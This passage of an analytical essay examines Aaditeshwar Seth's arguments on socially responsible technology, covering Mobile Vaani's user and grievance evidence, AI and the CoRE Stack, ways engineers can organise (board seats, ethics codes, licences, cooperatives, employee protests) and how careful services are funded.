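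Several of these processes look like design, and Seth's essay on ethical underpinnings lists the volunteers' incentive scheme as a "design element" that came out of deployment. His claim that design is not enough is therefore easiest to defend if it means that a team has to keep designing after release and that someone has to pay for that work.

### Evidence from users and grievances

In an automated phone survey of several hundred Mobile Vaani users, 67% of respondents agreed that, unlike other mass media, the service gave anybody a chance to speak. 64% said they had become more able to deal with problems in local government themselves, and 84% acknowledged strong support from volunteers. The weakest result was that only half said they had learned new ways to express their views. The survey had no comparison group, and because it covered only people already using the service, it provides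 little information about those who gave up on it or never got through.

Moitra and colleagues collected 98 stories from users of Mobile Vaani, most of them poor and from lower castes or tribal communities. Their method asks people to describe the most significant change that came from using the service, which helps show how it benefits users but is a poor way to measure how often it does. The storytellers came from among people who attended the service's district meetings and were presumably some of its more enthusiastic users. Two of the three researchers were involved in running the service or studying it from the inside, and the team brought in the third for an outsider's perspective.

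The study of grievances is more informative because it counts some failures. Chakraborty's doctoral thesis, *Building ICT-Based Information Flows to Improve Citizen-Government Engagement* (2018), which Seth supervised, describes a six-month pilot in four districts. People recorded grievances by phone. Volunteers listened to the recordings, chose which grievances to take up and recorded updates, which the system played to the people who had complained.

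| Stage of the pilot | Number |
|---|---|
| Recordings received | over 2,500 |
| Valid grievances | about 450 |
| Grievances taken up by volunteers | 40–45 |
| Grievances resolved | 30 |

Chakraborty emphasises that volunteers resolved almost 70% of the grievances they took up. But they chose those grievances themselves, and a caller with a valid complaint had only about a 7% chance of having it resolved through the pilot. The main constraint was the volunteers' time. About 40 attended the training meetings, and ten took an active part alongside their jobs, without extra pay. The published version, *Findings from a Civil Society Mediated and Technology Assisted Grievance Redressal Model* (2017), draws on more than 200 cases. According to the thesis, 30 of these came from the pilot and more than 180 from earlier years. All were successes, so they show how volunteers succeed but not how often.

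Volunteers succeeded mostly because they knew people. One knew a local politician who had promised bus shelters before an election and then forgotten about them, and the money came through soon after the volunteer got in touch. Another got a clogged drain cleared within a day by publishing the complaint on Mobile Vaani and in a newspaper. People described government helplines as less effective. One volunteer had reported that a primary school had no toilet, and officials closed the complaint as resolved without building one. According to a 2021 article in The India Forum about Gram Vaani's volunteers, centralised complaint systems also increase the distance between citizens and the state. This evidence doesn't show whether volunteers do better than helplines on the same complaints, but it does explain why people want someone to go with them.

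One failed complaint is especially relevant to Seth's concern with power. A man reported that a ration dealer was giving households less than their quota. When the volunteer asked him to bring witnesses, he withdrew, saying that the dealer belonged to the area's majority caste and that testifying could get him into trouble. The volunteer dropped the case. The man had been able to record his complaint, but he had no protection against reprisals, and none of Seth's five processes provides it.

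### How much say the users had

Seth says of Mobile Vaani that "most decisions were actually not taken in consultation with the users". The team studied its users and listened to their complaints, then decided what to do. It had planned to share moderation but kept control of it for more than six years because volunteers lacked time, computer experience and reliable internet access. In 2019 Seth called the project "almost" action research. A year later he wrote that it was more like Facebook and Twitter, whose managers also make the decisions and so carry more of the responsibility.

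Seth wants communities to choose a project's values by democratic discussion, but Mobile Vaani gave only its volunteers a vote, which they used to elect their coordinators. Ordinary callers had no vote and could not overrule a moderator. The case therefore supports a more modest principle than participation, which is that the people in charge should listen carefully and act on what they hear. This worked at Mobile Vaani because the team wanted to listen. A less willing team could follow the same processes without really listening.

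However, central control may have done some good. If the dominant-caste volunteers who objected to lower-caste callers had been moderating recordings, they could have rejected those callers' recordings for poor speech. Giving power to a community means giving much of it to whoever is already strongest there, so Seth has some reason to keep a few decisions with the team. He could still give users rights that don't depend on the team's goodwill, such as a published reason for each rejection and an appeal to someone outside Gram Vaani, both of which outsiders could check fairly easily.

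### AI systems and the CoRE Stack

Seth applies the same reasoning to AI. A team can audit its data and choose a definition of fairness before release, but he wants it to keep filling gaps in the data and retraining the model so that the model keeps meeting the standard the team promised. He also wants explanations and appeals for any automated decision, which depend on a team that accepts responsibility for mistakes and uses feedback to find them. On his own service, Mobile Vaani, developers built an algorithm that recommends recordings with a diverse mix of views, even if this makes users somewhat less satisfied, and the platform's managers set the policy it follows. That may be a good policy, but users would need an explanation to know it exists.

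In the 2025 interview, Seth said that AI could make services like Gram Vaani's more accessible by translating messages, but that it still struggles to judge which information applies in which situation. A phone does what its user tells it, whereas an AI system may give misinformation, so he thinks users need to question what they see or read. That would be hard for the callers Mobile Vaani was built for. If a voice assistant wrongly tells a farmer that she doesn't qualify for a subsidy, she will probably believe it and never complain. Appeals and feedback can't catch mistakes that nobody notices, so the team would have to check a sample of the answers itself.

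Seth's current project, the CoRE Stack, uses machine learning on satellite images to map land and water in rural areas. It suggests where a village might build a small dam or a farm pond. The rural jobs scheme often funds these structures, but officials tend to run it from the top down, and local power affects where the structures go. With the CoRE Stack, villagers can check the suggestions against what they know and submit their own demands. The village council still has to approve the plan, but villagers gain more say over what it considers and better evidence if it refuses.

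The CoRE Stack project has kept Mobile Vaani's reliance on go-betweens. Its *Implementation* page describes "landscape stewards", who learn to use the tools and may come from the village or a partner organisation. The *Start commoning* page directs them to Commons Connect, an app for drawing up village plans, and invites anyone to contribute datasets and code. On the *Community* page, the developers call the CoRE Stack "also a participation platform". But open code mostly gives control to people who can program, and a farmer's influence depends much more on the steward. If stewards favour their own caste or fields, as some Mobile Vaani volunteers favoured their own groups, the project will need a way for other villagers to complain about them.

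In its 2026 statement *Top-20 Finalists in the AI for ALL challenge*, the CoRE Stack team described its work as taking AI "to the ground in people-first ways". Elsewhere, CoRE Stack's developers say they still need to build methods for measuring impact. Until they have these methods, it will be hard to tell whether villages that use the tools get more of the ponds and dams they ask for, or whose fields get the water.

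## How engineers can organise to act on their values

Measuring whether villagers benefit costs money, as does most of what Seth wants managers to do after a system is released, and engineers seldom decide what their employer spends money on. Seth says in his preface that change has to come from technologists themselves, not from regulators or markets, so he needs to explain what holds well-meaning engineers back and how they could overcome it.

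### What stops well-meaning engineers

Seth's main explanation is that engineers' employers have other goals. Companies want profit and judge their staff by figures that lead to it. Governments want to monitor and administer people, and Seth suspects that some officials also see the industries around systems like Aadhaar as a chance to enrich themselves. These goals shape everyday work through the numbers a team reports. As he told Kannaiah, a team that measures itself by its user count will do anything to raise it. If the team instead had to count the government schemes its tool had helped people use, it would probably build something different.

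An engineer might object to her employer's goals if she saw the results, but "moral buffers" between departments keep her from seeing them. Seth says some firms also tell their engineers that they are changing the world. Employers have long used separate reporting lines to make it harder for workers to unionise, and he thinks these lines also stop departments from noticing that they disagree.

Seth names four factors that affect whether a team keeps to its values: separation of functions, clarity of mandate, political outlook and hierarchy. He saw the effects of separation at Gram Vaani. When the company was small, a moderator who noticed that a volunteer was making poor recordings would tell the field staff, who then coached the volunteer. After the company set up separate departments, these remarks stopped reaching the field staff, and managers took a while to notice. As the engineers and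 moderators lost touch with callers, they also seemed to become less sympathetic about problems such as dropped calls. The company eventually scheduled regular calls and meetings between departments to replace the earlier informal conversations.

A clear mandate gives staff something to appeal to. Gram Vaani's departments changed their priorities once the organisation accepted that training users was part of its job. In a hierarchy, a junior employee's warning may never reach anyone who can act on it.

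Seth's evidence on political outlook is weaker. He cites research that white-collar workers are less opposed to inequality than blue-collar workers and less inclined to join unions. He blames this difference for the Uber app's nudges to keep drivers on the road, and he notes that Uber's well-paid staff have said little publicly about drivers' falling earnings. But an engineer who sympathised with the drivers would have had the same targets to meet, and might have stayed quiet to keep her job.

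### The architect, the bee and the Lucas Plan

Seth still expects engineers to resist, since he believes they want to do useful work. To encourage them, he quotes a passage from *Capital* in which Marx says that a bee's cells put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect "raises his structure in imagination" before building it. Seth urges technologists to design a new system rather than work like bees within the specifications of the existing one.

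Marx was describing human labour in general, so every engineer is already an architect in his sense. Seth is reasonably concerned with who controls the plan, but his version makes the remedy sound like a change of attitude. An engineer can imagine a better product by herself, but she usually needs her employer's money and machines to make it.

Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer of aircraft components, ran into this problem in 1976, when the company was considering restructuring and layoffs. Shop stewards from its different sites and unions had already formed a joint committee called the Combine. Tony Benn, then the industry minister, encouraged them to write a plan of their own. They asked about 180 outside experts and organisations what a workforce with their skills could make, but few replied, so they sent a questionnaire to their own members. According to Seth, workers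 also visited hospitals and old people's homes to learn what people needed, and studied whether the products would sell.

The resulting plan contained about 150 ideas for saving jobs by putting the company's skills to new uses. They included vehicles for disabled people, portable life-support systems for emergencies, heat pumps and a hybrid petrol-electric engine. Workers built several of the products, and some went into use.

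Management rejected the plan. In their 1982 history *The Lucas Plan*, Hilary Wainwright and Dave Elliott describe a company that wanted to stay with the aerospace and defence products it knew, and that refused to recognise the Combine as a negotiating body. The stewards concluded that managers were defending their right to decide what the company made. Both explanations are believable, because a firm with steady military customers had little reason to enter a string of unfamiliar markets and even less reason to let its workforce choose them. Other companies later built large businesses on hybrid engines and heat pumps, so the workers had picked promising products, though nobody can know whether Lucas would have made money from them. In 1981 the company dismissed Mike Cooley, the design engineer who had helped lead the campaign and whose book *Architect or Bee?* Seth cites.

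### Seats on the board

Codetermination would have given the Lucas stewards a vote on their plan. In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 staff and half in companies with more than 2,000, where a chair whom the shareholders can choose breaks ties. Seth hopes that elected directors would take engineers' concerns to the company's leadership and give official standing to efforts such as the misinformation taskforce that a few Facebook employees set up.

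*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, provides the best evidence on what worker directors change. In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring worker directors in newly incorporated stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but kept the requirement for existing ones. The economists compared firms that incorporated shortly before the change with firms that did so shortly after. The firms with worker directors invested more in buildings and machinery and outsourced less of their production. They did not pay higher wages for the same workers, and their profits were not clearly different.

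Codetermination doesn't seem to drive investment away, then, which removes one of the usual arguments against it. But it changed these firms less than its supporters might hope, perhaps because the workers held only a third of the seats and shareholders could outvote them. The study did not examine whether the firms made more responsible products. Volkswagen is a discouraging example, because its employees elect half the supervisory board and the company still sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The worker directors may not have known about it, since a supervisory board depends heavily on managers for information.

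Even well-informed worker directors answer to the employees, who may want to keep a harmful product if their jobs depend on it. Seth briefly mentions proposals for user associations that would help govern platforms. These fit his aim of reducing inequalities of power better than codetermination does, because both the ration-shop customer and the programmer would have a representative.

He would also put social scientists on boards to watch how people use the technology. A social scientist would probably ask earlier than an engineer which groups a service was missing. But if shareholders appoint her, they can also replace her, so she would need some independent power, such as a right to publish her objections.

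### Ethics codes, contact with users and licences

Seth supports a proposal by the engineer Norman Balabanian to return to a code of ethics that the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, drew up in the 1970s. Balabanian wanted the code to emphasise disclosure and whistleblowing, and to reject the assumption that markets guarantee good social results. An engineer could cite such a code when she refused an order or reported a danger. But it would have less force than a doctor's code, because a regulator can stop a doctor from practising, while most software companies can hire people with no connection to the IEEE. The code would strengthen the engineer's argument, but she would still need a law against retaliation to protect her.

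Much also depends on who writes an ethics code. *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (2020) examined 15 codes, ten from professional associations and five from companies, and found that the only noun phrase they all used was "personal data". It places companies and professional associations among the powerful groups that get to define harm. A company is unlikely to write a code that helps its employees expose it.

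Direct contact between engineers and users is much easier to arrange. If Gram Vaani's engineers had spent a few days each year with the callers whose lines kept dropping, they might have fixed the help features sooner. Employers are most likely to accept this remedy because they don't have to give up any control. It works well when the problem is engineers' ignorance, but having engineers visit Uber's drivers will not change the company's targets.

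Restrictive licences would give engineers some control over how their work is used after they release it. In his post for ICTworks, Seth suggests using intellectual property rights to limit an innovation to socially good purposes. His book covers licences that could do this. One, the Hippocratic License, lets people use software freely unless they use it to violate human rights. Another, the Peer Production License, lets worker-owned businesses use a work commercially, but not firms that profit from hired labour. The copyright holder can sue anyone who breaks the terms.

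In most companies, though, the employer holds the copyright, so these licences are more useful to university researchers and independent programmers than to the employees Seth mainly addresses. Many projects also won't use code released under them, because the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open-source software much of the industry follows, does not accept licences that forbid particular uses. And an army that wants a restricted program can usually pay someone to write another.

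### Platform cooperatives and the commons

Engineers could help build a platform cooperative instead of reforming an employer. Workers or users own the service, and each member has one vote. Seth hopes that cooperatives will eventually form a "commons-based economy", in which they buy what they need from the ordinary economy, share it among themselves and produce goods for one another. As they grew, they would depend less on outside suppliers and gradually let the rest of the world join. Seth cites free and open-source software as proof that people will innovate without owning the result. They do, but large companies pay many of its programmers, so it is weaker evidence that a commons could support itself.

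Tortorici (2026), reporting on a survey with 86 respondents, counts 27 active platform cooperatives. One well-known example is The Drivers Cooperative, which began competing with Uber and Lyft in New York in 2021, signed up 12,000 drivers and opened in Denver in 2024. Signing up is easy, so we can't tell from that figure how many drivers make a living from it. The cooperative still addresses a complaint in platform.coop's *When Co-op Principles Go Digital* that couriers have no control over the systems they rely on. However, it has difficulty raising money. Uber could subsidise fares for years by selling shares to investors, while a cooperative that gives every member an equal vote has much less to offer an investor.

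### Two campaigns against employers

Unlike most of these remedies, collective pressure doesn't require the consent of managers, shareholders or legislators. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) argues that individual engineers usually have little power to change corporate strategy, and that the most notable improvements in how technology is used and regulated have come from collective action, including by technology workers. In 2019 Seth cited protests at Facebook and Google as successes that had drawn a responsible response from management.

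The best-known protest by Google employees was against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses, but the employees feared that the military would use it to help select targets. The protest led Google not to renew the contract and to publish principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google removed that commitment less than seven years later, in February 2025, arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

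In the second campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, current and former Microsoft employees want the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. They circulated petitions and disrupted company events in 2025, including Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebration. In May Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza. In August The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Protesters then occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

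Microsoft fired several of the employees involved during the year, saying they had seriously breached its policies. The campaigners said the company was punishing them for opposing complicity in the war. In September, after a new review, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry because the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The campaign welcomed this as an unprecedented win but objected that most of the military's business with Microsoft would continue. The Guardian's sources said the intelligence unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

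It is hard to say how much the employees achieved at Microsoft. Smith credited the newspaper's reporting, which contained evidence that the company's earlier reviews had missed. The protests probably made that evidence harder to ignore. Some protesters had lost their jobs months before the company conceded anything.

### Whether engineers will take the risk

Those dismissals are the obvious reason for an engineer to do nothing. Her risk also depends on her position. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) advises people who design ethics tools to ask whether the intended user has enough power to press for the changes a tool recommends. It adds that advocates can sometimes keep going longer if fewer people notice their work. Working unnoticed is sensible for someone whose visa depends on her job, but it conflicts with Seth's call to organise, because colleagues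 can't join a campaign they don't know about. A union or a large petition lowers each person's risk by spreading it among many people, so the first few to speak up take most of it.

Engineers may also not want what Seth wants. Petcoff and Tarnoff (2021), in *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power*, say that technology workers are in a "contradictory location", since many earn high salaries and identify with management but still work under an employer's control. An engineer paid partly in shares gains when the company squeezes more profit from its drivers. Both campaigns suggest that such people will sometimes act against their financial interest. But both protests were about war, which people find easier to condemn than a slow complaints process, and the thousands who signed were still a small part of either workforce. Seth trusts in education, and has designed an ethics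 course for computer science students.

Any leverage engineers have comes from being hard to replace. In *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?*, Thaa warns that AI threatens this bargaining power but still sees potential for coalitions based on workers' wish to make things that are useful to others. If she is right about AI, engineers have a reason to secure legal protections and board seats while their employers still need them.

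### Who pays for careful management

A company that trains its poorest users and follows up their complaints has costs that a careless competitor avoids. Seth knows this from Gram Vaani, a for-profit company. Seth (2019) reports in *The Elusive Model of Technology, Media, Social Development, and Financial Sustainability* that Gram Vaani had raised about $600,000 from two investors, the Media Development Investment Fund and the Indian Angel Network. The company planned to use equity raised between 2013 and 2015 to make Mobile Vaani large enough to attract advertisers.

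The team soon found that very local news brought in listeners cheaply, but they were mostly young men near towns who were already better off. Women and poor families cost more to reach and needed more complicated help. In slides for a seminar at the University of Oslo, Seth reported that gaining a user cost 35 rupees or less in 17 volunteer clubs and more than 50 in three others. He associates the cheaper clubs with educated young men and the expensive ones with women.

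Gram Vaani kept trying to reach people besides the young men, which a company that cared only about growth would not have done. By 2019 it had failed to raise any further equity. Its spending on poorer users was probably not the only reason, since Seth says that investors also thought its whole business too risky and that few brands were ready to advertise to villages this way. The company was too small to attract advertisers and could not raise the money to grow.

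Gram Vaani survived on grants and on paid campaigns for other organisations, mostly about health, gender rights and financial literacy. Unlike advertisers, donors wanted to reach the poorest people. But very few of them funded work on holding local government to account, which was one of the reasons for starting the service, and the campaigns came to take up most of the team's time. The government also paid for some health programmes, but it did not adopt a successful pilot that phoned workers on the rural jobs scheme when their wages were sent and let them dispute the amount. Seth suspects that officials avoid funding anything that helps people challenge them, though he admits that Gram Vaani may have presented itself badly.

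Grants let the company keep serving poor users but drew it away from what it had most wanted to do for them. In 2019 it was planning to offer its new app to commercial investors with a pitch based on user numbers and "no mention of impact". Seth later criticised a similar measure when he spoke to Kannaiah. The company needed the money, and it is hard to blame its managers, but if they felt they had to leave their social purpose out of the pitch, an engineer at an ordinary start-up has little chance of including it.

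Seth has suggested several other sources of money, including subscriptions from women's savings groups and trade unions, and profits from better-off users to fund services for poorer ones. He told Kannaiah in 2025 that simple tools need little marketing and that universities can support them, which is roughly how the CoRE Stack works. These ideas may sustain a modest service, but none of them stops a careless service from undercutting a careful one. A law could prevent this by making every large platform pay for training and for handling complaints. Seth mentions taxes as a possible way to help meet the cost, but that would require action from the same governments he distrusts.
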